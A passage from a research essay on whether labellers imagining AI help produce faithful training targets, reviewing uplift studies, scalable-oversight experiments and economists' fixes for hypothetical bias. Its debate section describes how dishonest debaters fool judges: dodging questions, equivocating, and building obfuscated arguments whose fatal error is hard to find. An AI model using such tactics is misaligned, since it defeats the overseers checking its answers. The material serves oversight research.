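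People's beliefs could therefore become too pessimistic as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. A forecast of a 24% saving might be too low for some of that work.

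### Whether experience improves predictions

Schläpfer and Fischhoff propose that unfamiliar tasks make stated choices unreliable. If so, people who have used AI should predict its effects better. Yu and colleagues tested a similar idea in their third study, which randomly assigned 592 people to five groups. Two groups first did two tasks with AI, two groups did two tasks alone, and the last group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

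People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, and those who had started alone used it on 27.7%. Those who had started alone used AI no less than the questionnaire group did, so the difference came from starting with AI. People who had started with AI also agreed less that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Working alone usually is faster on tasks this easy, so their beliefs had become slightly less accurate.

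This is decent evidence that a few minutes of use don't correct the error, but weaker evidence that use makes it worse. Yu and colleagues asked about time after the last task, when participants who had just chosen AI had a reason to think the choice had been sensible. They also acknowledge that inertia could explain the higher use, and one participant wrote of "already using the chatbot". The timer was hidden, so participants didn't find out how long either method had taken.

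Longer experience with AI doesn't seem to make people's estimates much more accurate either. In the speedup paper, Yu and colleagues found that how often people used AI did not predict the size of their error. Most of METR's developers had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models before the trial. Becker and colleagues saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and at the end the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

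Experience may fail here because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Someone who burns a cake, by contrast, sees the result and can adjust the oven next time. People are much better at predicting unaided work, at least on short tasks, which they have practised all their lives, usually noticing how long it took. So the familiarity account may well be right about experience that comes with a visible result, which these studies mostly did not test.

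People who know about the error seem to give lower estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI. On questions about the value of their work, which METR considers more meaningful, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. METR weakly favours the explanation that they corrected their estimates because they know about the earlier trial. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do, and the survey results don't establish which explanation is right.

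*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that learners handed less of their work to an AI assistant when they received feedback on how they had been using it. This finding doesn't establish whether feedback also helps people predict how much they will use AI.

Experience with AI can also distort people's beliefs about how well they work without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game in which the aim is to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Players with AI help held 27.3 discs on average, while players without it held 21.5. Once the help was removed, the first group had no reliable advantage but still rated their own success higher than the second group did. Among the players who had received help, those who did better with it tended to do worse alone. A labeller who has just lost access to a model may therefore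 overrate the answers she writes without it.

In the third study by Yu and colleagues, the two groups had the same chatbot and the same kind of easy tasks, but one used AI about 60% more often than the other. The groups differed only in their previous two tasks. What a person would do with a model therefore depends on what she has recently done with it, which also makes a faithful target harder to define. A developer who asks labellers to imagine having access has to decide whether they should imagine their first day with the model or their hundredth, since the two may call for different demonstrations.

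### From minutes to answers

No known study has compared the answers people write when they imagine having AI's help with the answers they write when they actually have it. Several studies address part of the question.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with a language model's help. The model raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated those scores by about 4, even though they had already seen the model's replies and written their answers. A labeller who has to guess how good her answers would have been with an imagined tool has less information than they did, so there is little reason to expect her to be more accurate.

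Other studies look at what people expect a model to know. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examined how people's expectations about a model's answer to one question changed after they were told whether it had answered another correctly. People gave reasons such as "This question is just math, it should know", or assumed that a model would do badly on anything they could look up online. These rules are sensible for judging a person or a calculator, but not always for a language model.

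How much people follow an AI's advice affects the content of a demonstration more directly, because it determines whether the AI's reply ends up in the answer. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) asked people whether they preferred an AI adviser that used information selected by a human expert, by an algorithm, or by both together. People liked the combination best, but their preferences had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the advice they received. A labeller's statement that she would trust one model more than another may therefore be a poor guide to which model's replies she would copy.

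Researchers can also misjudge how people will respond to AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore, in which people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. On one task, predicting romantic attraction, researchers had wrongly expected people to shun the algorithm. The preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own, which is the choice a labeller usually faces.

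Some direct evidence also suggests that AI help changes what people produce. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI. Some developers in the second trial told METR that the quality of their code, the amount of documentation they wrote and the number of tests they added differed depending on whether they had AI. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, May 2026) notes that a different set of tasks may also become worth doing. A developer who wrote the code by hand while imagining he had the tool would have had to guess all of these differences, and a correct forecast of the time would not have helped him.

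In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, more than 81% of people's conversations with the chatbot consisted of a single exchange, and 41% of their prompts were copies of the instructions. Someone who imagines a careful conversation with the chatbot, with follow-up questions and corrections, would usually overestimate how much they would interact with it.

Other people used the chatbot in ways that are hard to anticipate. One person, asked to name an Olympic medallist, typed "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?", so she came up with the answer herself and the chatbot only confirmed it. Another, asked whether to divert a runaway trolley, had already decided and wanted three sentences to justify the decision. A third, who had to add seven numbers, gave the chatbot two or three at a time and did some of the sums in between without it. An imagined demonstration could easily have matched the first person's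 real one, and it could have matched the second person's decision but probably not the three sentences.

The researchers could use the same 24 tasks to compare real and imagined access, the comparison that the payment experiments suggest. They would need one more group, who would see each task without the chatbot and write the answer they think they would give with it.

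## Oversight experiments in which the help was real or played by people

Researchers who study oversight have already done half of such a comparison by giving people real models and hard questions and recording the answers. Most chose questions with known answers, so they could also count the mistakes. To be a faithful target, an imagined answer would have to include those mistakes too, and it isn't obvious that a developer should want that.

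### People with an unreliable assistant

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study oversight with existing models. Researchers pick a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the answers. Cotra called this sandwiching because the model's ability is between the abilities of the two groups.

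Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version at Anthropic, with an answer key in place of the experts. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU has exam questions from high school to professional level. QuALITY has questions about stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but people had only five minutes per question. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes, and then another 100 without it.

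| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either the model or people alone, which was encouraging for oversight at the time, but the experiment was small. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each set who had done far better alone than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU), because such a person didn't need the help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which an overseer would never see in practice. Seeing the answers doesn't seem to have taught people much, as their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between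 the first half of the questions and the second.

People's notes are more useful than their scores for judging imagined help. People learned to trust the model on historical facts and distrust its arithmetic, although one found that it could do calculus. Some asked for definitions before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Some checked whether the model contradicted itself by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation between questions. With the stories, people asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. They developed these habits by watching the model fail. Someone who only imagined the model would be unlikely to guess that it could do calculus but not arithmetic.

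Real help also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose by 18 points. The four people's combined vote was wrong on 19% of the MMLU questions where its confidence was at the top of the scale. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

### Knowing when to defer

The success on MMLU may not have required any skill at catching the model's mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) went back to the conversations and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. A second batch of data showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered on their own if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. But harder questions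 could also lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself.

A rough calculation supports their suggestion. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and picks one of the four options at random for the rest. She scores 57%, the same as people working without the model. If she instead copies the model whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, she scores 75.6%. People using the model scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points less than people achieved. Recchia and colleagues also found no link there between longer conversations and mistakes. People could check the model's claims against the story, which may explain the extra points.

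A labeller who imagines having the model can't use this strategy, because she has nothing to copy. The strategy is also a poor form of oversight, because it adds nothing once the model has all the person's knowledge.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that most people know little about. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers put the questions directly to the model, GPT-3.5, it got three of each person's four right. People got 55% right before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by copying its direct answers.

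Each person faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people still got it right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person had caught the model in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. So people caught the model's mistake by questioning it in only about a fifth of the 192 cases.

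Such results are common outside oversight research too. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

### Research that supports a wrong answer

In the first experiment, people couldn't look anything up. In the second, 106 freelancers could. Each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks, in these steps:

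1. She read the question and set a slider to show how likely she thought each of the two options was.
2. She read an answer by GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and moved the slider again. The instructions warned her that the AI was right most of the time but not always.
3. She researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and moved the slider a last time.

On average, people were more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even on questions where the answer was wrong. The same happened in a later group of 39 people, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports existing beliefs. An AI's answer makes many small claims in support of its conclusion, and people may have become more confident in the conclusion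 each time they confirmed one.

Good research should on average make people less sure of a wrong answer. But a search can turn up the same material that misled the model, and the experiment can't distinguish the effect of that material from the effect of one-sided reading.

Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by the AI, of things to look up to help them test its answer. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers were useless, but the result gives no reason to assume that assisted answers are better.

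The similar scores may also come from different answers. If two people each get about 74% of two-option questions right and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 38 questions in 100. They disagree on fewer if both find the same questions hard.

An imagined reply might cause the same bias as a real one. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators' beliefs about what a model would say could influence them even if they haven't seen its answer. This could happen to a labeller who guesses the model's reply and then looks for support for it, and her guess is probably wrong more often than a good model's answer. No known experiment has tested whether people defend imagined replies as they defend real ones.

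Recchia and colleagues also tried to use people's work as demonstrations. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversations from the first experiment and told it to imitate the person's strategy on 72 new questions. The best set of conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, but none raised it by the 10 points that would have earned the participant a bonus. They also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of online research by the two top scorers in the second experiment. The trained model then wrote similar records for 362 new questions without doing any searches, so it had the same missing-reply problem as a labeller and had to make up its findings. Giving GPT-4o these records didn't make its answers more accurate than asking it directly.

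*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the published version, cautions that the negative results apply only to the simple methods tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### What the assistant shows

Whether people over-rely on a model depends partly on which of its outputs they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI rater did the same job by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%.

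The AI was much weaker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It got 60.5% of those right, while a majority vote of unaided people got 71.3% right. Using people's votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then compared nine ways of showing people the AI's work, each with a separate group of about 70 people, plus a group that worked unaided. They defined overreliance as doing worse than the unaided group on sentences the AI got wrong. Among the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided people were right on 71.3% of those the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With search results and selected quotations, people's accuracy rose to 79.3% where the AI was right and stayed about the same, at 64.0%, where it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached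 about 86% where the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

The best form of help therefore showed people only the search results and quotations, without the AI's opinion. With these people's votes, the combined system reached 91.3% overall.

By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped them, and the full display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

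All nine conditions used the same underlying AI, so a labeller told to "answer as if you had the model" would also need to know whether to imagine seeing a verdict or only quotations. If she has never used either display, she is unlikely to predict that the fuller one would mislead her.

### Judges who hear two sides

Another way to reduce overreliance is to have AI systems argue against each other. In one of Jain and colleagues' nine conditions, raters saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The opposing arguments didn't mislead raters when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but they didn't help when the verdict was right.

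Carro, Mester and colleagues tested longer debates with human judges as part of a study with 507 participants, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The debates were about scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns each. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend one of the statements, true or false. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

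The share of judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With the single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but guessing gives 50%, so a group that starts at 41.3% would tend to improve just by guessing again. The published percentages also imply only 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

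Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave a larger gain in accuracy, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Researchers who use a language model as the judge to save money could therefore conclude that debate harms judgement when it helps people, or that it helps when it harms them.

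### People in place of the model

When Irving and Askell wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in 2019, no model could hold a serious debate, so they proposed having people play the debaters. Designers of computer interfaces do something similar in "Wizard of Oz" tests, in which a hidden person types the replies of a program that doesn't exist yet. But in Irving and Askell's version, the judge knows that the debaters are people.

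When a person plays the model, the labeller gets replies she couldn't have written herself, which imagined access can't give her. If a pharmacist answers her query about simvastatin, for example, she has to decide whether to believe the answer.

In Irving and Askell's first prototype, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. At the end, each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result because a judge could expose the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People are slow at inventing consistent details, but a trained AI might not be.

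They also tried debates between experts on questions in theoretical computer science. In an early one, even the layperson who had sat through the debate picked the dishonest expert. That person had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges who read the transcript identified the honest expert.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano took this further with colleagues at OpenAI, in debates about physics puzzles that confuse most people but are easy for some experts. Dishonest players found tactics that the rules didn't cover. They dodged questions by calling them ambiguous, or spoke first and framed the problem in a misleading way that the honest player struggled to undo. They also exploited words with two meanings. For example, a liar could claim that a festival from Thursday to Sunday lasts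 five days by adding three days for Thursday to Saturday and two for Saturday to Sunday. Each count is correct separately, but the total includes Saturday twice.

The researchers changed the rules to deal with each of these tactics, but found another that they couldn't counter. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose a liar presents a calculation with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the result is false without knowing where the error is, and a judge who checks five steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. The judge also can't reject every argument that the other side calls flawed, because a liar would call sound arguments flawed too.

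Barnes and Christiano think that such obfuscated arguments may limit iterated amplification as well as debate. A theoretical paper listed by UK AISI describes the problem as one of computation, since the liar's strategy takes little but forces the honest side to do far more. According to Carro and colleagues, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) have proposed a form of debate that would reduce the problem. A labeller who imagines a model's help would probably picture a reply that is clearly right, or one with a mistake she could spot, rather than an obfuscated argument.

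In Ought's Factored Cognition project, people played the models in iterated amplification. Teams split up questions and combined the answers. The project is closer to the real scheme than the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, which involved no people.

Human stand-ins can't imitate everything about a model. To catch contradictions, participants in Bowman and colleagues' study wiped the model's memory and asked again, but a person remembers what they said. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues ran into a similar limit when they tried to stop debaters from switching between meanings. They wanted a debater to be able to question an earlier copy of the opponent, who hadn't yet seen where the argument was going. Since people can't be copied, a teammate had to answer from the opponent's notes up to that point.

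A person who plays a model also makes human mistakes. He won't do calculus correctly and then fail at simple sums, and he is less likely to drop a correct claim as soon as someone contradicts him. A labeller who practises with a human stand-in could learn to check for the wrong errors.

Skill is easier to supply. Irving and Askell note that domain experts may be good only at telling the truth, so later researchers hired people who could argue either side. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments in which members of New York University's debate team argued about a story that the judge couldn't read. According to Carro and colleagues, debate beats a single adviser in experiments like these, where only the debaters can see the text.

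ESSEC Metalab notes that expert debaters were expensive and that language models can now do the job. People are therefore mainly useful as stand-ins for a model with knowledge that no current model has.

### Faithful targets and good ones

Suppose a model's answer wrongly states that a small glass of grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin. A labeller with real access to the model is busy and copies this into her answer. If she were only imagining that access, she wouldn't know what the model's answer would be, so she would advise the patient to ask a pharmacist. This second answer is unfaithful to what she does with real access, but it is clearly the better one to train on.

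This could happen often. On the low-confidence sentences that Jain and colleagues' AI got wrong, unaided raters were more accurate than raters who saw its reasoning and verdict. A labeller who only imagines having that AI knows no more than an unaided person, so she would probably judge those sentences better than she would with its help.

A good target, in this sense, is an answer the developer would want the model to give, whether or not any assisted person would have written it. Irving and Askell's account of their goal supports aiming for good targets. They call it "engineering rather than science" because they want the best version of human judgement, not a record of how people usually judge. Developers can train the judges, change the instructions or stop using judges who do badly. The aim can be quite modest compared with reflective equilibrium. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for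 Truthfulness*, another FAR.AI talk, sets out the hope that every answer rests on something a person fully understood, with little deference to the model. An answer that someone copied because it sounded right fails that standard, even if it perfectly records what that person would do.

But imagined answers are better only where the model is wrong. On the sentences that the AI got right, real help improved raters' accuracy by 8 points with quotations and by about 15 with the full display. To keep only the imagined answers that are better, a developer would need to know which of the model's replies are wrong. If she can check that, she can usually train on the checked answers without needing the imagined ones. She could partly avoid this problem by using the model's confidence, which indicates where mistakes are likely but not what they are.

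The best reason to want faithful targets is that they come with a track record. Suppose a developer finds that labellers using a model are right on 90% of 1,000 questions that experts can check. She then has some reason to trust the same labellers, using the same model, on similar questions that nobody can check. But she can't infer from this result how accurate people would be if they only imagined having the model. Their answers could be better or worse, so she would have to measure them separately.

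The track record applies to unchecked questions only if they are similar to the checked ones. Recchia and colleagues found that the success Bowman and colleagues had seen on exam questions disappeared on subjects that people knew little about. A developer who relied on the earlier figures would have been wrong about those subjects even if the targets had been perfectly faithful.

Faithful answers also expose errors that the developer needs to see. Jain and colleagues recorded what raters did with the AI's verdict, and so discovered that it misled them. If they had asked raters to imagine each display, the raters might well have described careful checking, which would have made the full display look best. Similarly, a system that learns to predict human feedback will overestimate how well people can catch persuasive mistakes if its examples leave out the cases in which a persuasive reply fooled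 someone.

A developer can use real assisted answers to find errors without having to train on them. She can record them on questions with known solutions, measure how often people copy a mistake, and correct those answers before training. She could then test whether a different display reduces the copying, as showing quotations without a verdict did for the less practised raters in Jain and colleagues' study. Less copying makes the assisted answers better, so a training target that matches them faithfully is more often a good one.

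Questions about values may have no answer key. If someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, the labeller's own judgement is a large part of what the developer wants to capture. An assisted answer may be faithful and still contain mostly the model's opinion, because she deferred to it. An imagined answer would contain more of her own opinion but leave out any consideration she would have accepted if the model had raised it. A developer could record her view before and after she reads the model's reply, as Recchia and colleagues did with their sliders, and ask her to explain any change.

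## Tests of methods for narrowing the gap

Economists have tried for about thirty years to make imaginary choices match real ones. Most of their methods are a paragraph of text or one extra question, so a developer could try one of these on labellers in an afternoon. But economists designed the methods for people who know what they are choosing and don't have to pay for it, which limits how much they can help someone who is imagining a model.

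### Warning people about the bias

The best-known method is cheap talk. Just before people answer, a researcher tells them that others have overstated what they would pay, suggests why, and asks them to answer as if the money were real.

In *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods* (1996), a report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Cummings and Osborne tested such a warning on groups of people in Atlanta, many of them students. They first spent up to an hour earning money in a trading game. Each group then voted by secret ballot on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a cause, such as a guide to testing well water for poor households in Albuquerque. In a real vote, everyone paid on the spot if more than half said yes. In an imaginary vote, nobody paid, but the researcher asked people to vote as they would if the payment were real.

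The warning took about five minutes to read aloud. The researcher told people that in earlier groups, 45% had voted yes when the payment was imaginary and 27% when it was real. The researcher then said that people like to see good things happen and may forget that $10 spent on this cause is $10 they can't spend on groceries. The researcher also described how to think about the vote, ending with "I wouldn't throw my money around".

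| Cause | Imaginary vote | Imaginary, with warning | Imaginary, after practice | Real vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural habitats in Georgia | 42.6% yes | 27.0% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Well-water guide in Albuquerque | 46.4% | 34.5% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3% | 48.5% | – | 48.9% |
| Walking and cycling trail in Atlanta | 21.6% | – | – | 24.5% |

For the first three causes, the imaginary vote was 17 to 19 points higher than the real one, and the warning brought it within 5 points. The groups were small, with only 33 people hearing the warning about the rainforest. Taken together, the three comparisons are consistent with anything from a slight overcorrection to a remaining gap of about 11 points, which would still be a clear improvement.

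People may have moved towards the figure they had just heard. Cummings and Osborne checked this by leaving the figures out of the Albuquerque warning, and 33.9% voted yes, almost the same as before. But people who heard that version still learned which way to move. This could make the imaginary vote less accurate for the Atlanta trail, where it was already about right. Cummings and Osborne didn't try the warning there, and they couldn't explain why the trail differed from the other causes.

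Warning people about hypothetical bias before they answer, a method known as cheap talk, became popular after *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Cummings and Taylor, 1999) appeared in a leading economics journal. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) pooled 67 studies and found that these warnings lower stated values by about 20%. In experiments that don't try to reduce the bias, the median ratio of stated to paid amounts is 1.58, which a 20% cut would lower to 1.26. If there were no bias to begin with, the same cut would make people understate what they would pay by 20%.

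Penn and Hu also found that warnings lower values more when the bias is larger, which would limit such damage. But some of that pattern could be chance, because when an unwarned group happens to state high amounts, both the bias and the warning's effect look large.

Individual tests are much less consistent than the average suggests. Xhakollari and colleagues examined 12 choice experiments that tested a warning and published its wording. Three found that the warning worked, four had mixed results and five found that it didn't work. In two of the five failures, one about mandarin oranges and the other about extending a local trail, there may have been nothing to correct. As Xhakollari and colleagues describe them, all three successes compared people who heard a warning with people who didn't, and none had a group who really paid. They therefore show that warnings lower stated amounts, but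 not that the lower amounts are closer to what people would pay.

Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, complain that researchers tend to treat anything that lowers stated values as a cure. They add that a warning can change what people think they are voting on. Someone who hears that many supporters later voted no might conclude that the product was disappointing, or that other people will find a way not to pay. Either thought could lower the value she states, even if she was already answering carefully.

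A developer could warn labellers: "People who imagine having this model usually say they would check its sources. People who have it often don't. Please answer as you really would." This might well make labellers more realistic about checking, but it could make them less accurate about how often they would consult the model. In the first study by Yu and colleagues, people said they would use the model for 33% of tasks, while actual use was 47%. If a warning about exaggeration cut stated use by a fifth, it would fall to 26%.

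Practice may be more useful to labellers than a warning. The people in the practice column of the table cast an imaginary vote on one cause, then a real vote on it, and then an imaginary vote on another. Their last vote didn't differ significantly from the real vote on the second cause, although for Albuquerque it was 7 points lower. Cummings and Osborne expected people to learn to anticipate a real question, so practice may have worked partly by making the last vote feel binding.

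The equivalent for a labeller would be to work through 20 questions while imagining she has the model, redo them with the model, and then work through new ones while imagining it again. She might find that she had imagined checking 15 of the model's replies but checked only four when she had it. The people who practised with AI in the third study by Yu and colleagues had no chance to make this comparison.

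### Asking how sure people are

Another method corrects the answers afterwards. People say whether they would pay, then rate how sure they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10. The researcher counts a "yes" as a "no" if the rating is below a cutoff. According to Penn and Hu (2023), Champ and colleagues in 1997 counted a "yes" only if the person was completely certain. Other researchers ask whether people are "probably" or "definitely" sure.

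The cutoff makes a large difference to the result. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 people say they would pay for a nature reserve. Of these, 50 give a rating of at least 7, 42 give at least 8, and 20 give a 10, so the corrected share of supporters is 50%, 42% or 20%, depending on the cutoff. If 42% would really pay, a cutoff of 8 gives the correct share and a cutoff of 10 gives less than half of it. But a researcher needs data on real payments to know which cutoff is right, and those data would make the survey unnecessary.

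Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, pooled the available studies and found that this method corrects stated values better than warnings do. They report strong evidence that it can remove all the bias or even overcorrect, and they call for more studies in which people really pay. Atozou and colleagues' estimates imply that certainty corrections reduce the ratio of stated to paid amounts by about 47%, compared with about 25% for warnings. A 47% reduction would lower the median ratio of 1.58 to about 0.83, so people who had overstated by 58% would understate by about 17%.

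The average results look better than this example. Among the comparisons Atozou and colleagues collected, the median ratio was 1.08 where researchers had used some correction, so some of those corrections must have been about the right size. But researchers who already have the real payments can try several cutoffs and report the one that fits. It is therefore unclear how well a cutoff from one study would work in the next.

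The correction also changes only doubtful "yes" answers, which it turns into "no". If a labeller underestimates how often she would consult a model, the correction would make her error worse.

It would be better to use the question to choose which items need the real model. The developer could ask, "How sure are you that you would write the same answer after reading the model's reply?" and give the labeller real access wherever she has doubts. The developer would use her rating only to decide where to look, so nobody would have to know in advance which way she errs. But people can be confident and wrong, as the students in Nairobi were about the card problem. A labeller who has never heard of a problem with grapefruit juice could be completely sure that the juice is safe with simvastatin, and the developer would then skip the item on which the model would have helped most.

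### Making the answer count

Carson and Groves call a survey question consequential if people think their answers might influence a decision they care about. They reject the idea that answers are "hypothetical" just because no money changes hands. A survey of voters can be consequential even if no individual answer takes effect directly. If an answer can't influence anything, every answer is equally good for the respondent, and economic theory can't predict what people will say. Many experiments on hypothetical bias compare real payments with inconsequential questions, which Carson and Groves consider "completely useless" for judging consequential surveys.

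Their best example comes from Rhode Island, where a survey informed a decision about a water supply. At a price of $250, 48% of respondents were in favour. Residents later held a binding vote at the same price, and 46% were in favour. The match is impressive, but this is a single case, and like the votes on Swiss citizenship it compares groups rather than individuals.

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested the idea in a field experiment on public goods. Its four versions ranged from choices with binding payments to choices with no direct financial effect. The results suggest that people can answer surveys truthfully as long as they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Telling people that their answers count doesn't guarantee that they believe it, and those who do may also differ in other ways, such as trusting the government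 more.

Emphasising that a survey matters may have the same effect as a warning. Carson and Groves cite an experiment by Bulte and colleagues in which the two approaches gave similar average values.

People can have a reason to answer a survey untruthfully even when their answers can affect what happens. A shopper who likes the look of a new product has a reason to say she would buy it, because her answer might encourage the company to sell it and she can decide later whether to buy. Carson and Groves think this is why surveys tend to overpredict sales of new products. With charitable donations, people have a reason to overstate in the survey what they would give, and then to give less than the cause is worth to them in the hope that others will pay. The gap between the two amounts then reflects errors in both, so actual donations are not a good measure of what the survey should have found.

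People can also understate because they take a survey seriously. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, a paper that builds on the work of Vossler and colleagues, considers people who believe that their answers count but doubt that the government will deliver. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* derives a simple formula for people who are neutral about risk:

stated value = value if delivery is certain × perceived chance of delivery

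Someone who would pay $50 for a clean river, but thinks she has only a 60% chance of getting one, would say $30. A researcher who then cut her answer by 20% to correct for exaggeration would get $24, which is even further from the $50 she would pay.

A labeller's answers already have consequences, so her incentives depend on what she thinks the answers are for. If she believes her employer is deciding whether to buy the model, she has the same reason as the shopper to say she would use it constantly, since she can always ignore it later. If she thinks the employer will use her answers to set quotas, she has a reason to play down how much time the model would save. A developer could remove both motives by telling labellers what their answers will and won't affect, provided they believe it.

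### Promising to tell the truth

Jacquemet, Joule and Luchini (2009) used an oath, a method borrowed from courtrooms. Before a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, they asked bidders to swear on their honour to give honest answers.

It's normally hard to tell whether a bid is honest, because only the bidder knows what the object is worth to her. Experimenters solve this by setting the value themselves. If they promise to buy the item back from her for $8 if she wins, for example, her honest bid is $8. In auctions of this sort, Jacquemet and colleagues found that the oath alone did better than any of their other versions, including those with real money.

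They also auctioned contributions to the protection of dolphins, where only the bidders knew how much that protection was worth to them. The oath lowered the highest bids, as one would expect if people had been exaggerating. But it led some people to bid a positive amount when they would otherwise have bid zero to opt out. Additional experiments suggested that the oath made people more motivated to tell the truth.

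The oath is therefore more promising for labellers than a warning, because it can shift answers in either direction without anyone telling labellers which way people usually err. A labeller who swears to describe honestly how she would use a model might admit that she would rarely check its output and that she would use it for simple sums.

All four methods can improve what a labeller reports about her own habits, but they can't give her information she doesn't have. A voter in Atlanta knew what the water guide was and what else she could do with $10, so she could find her real answer by thinking harder or being more honest with herself. But a labeller who has sworn to tell the truth about grapefruit and simvastatin can truthfully say only that she doesn't know what the model would reply.

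### The right rate with the wrong items

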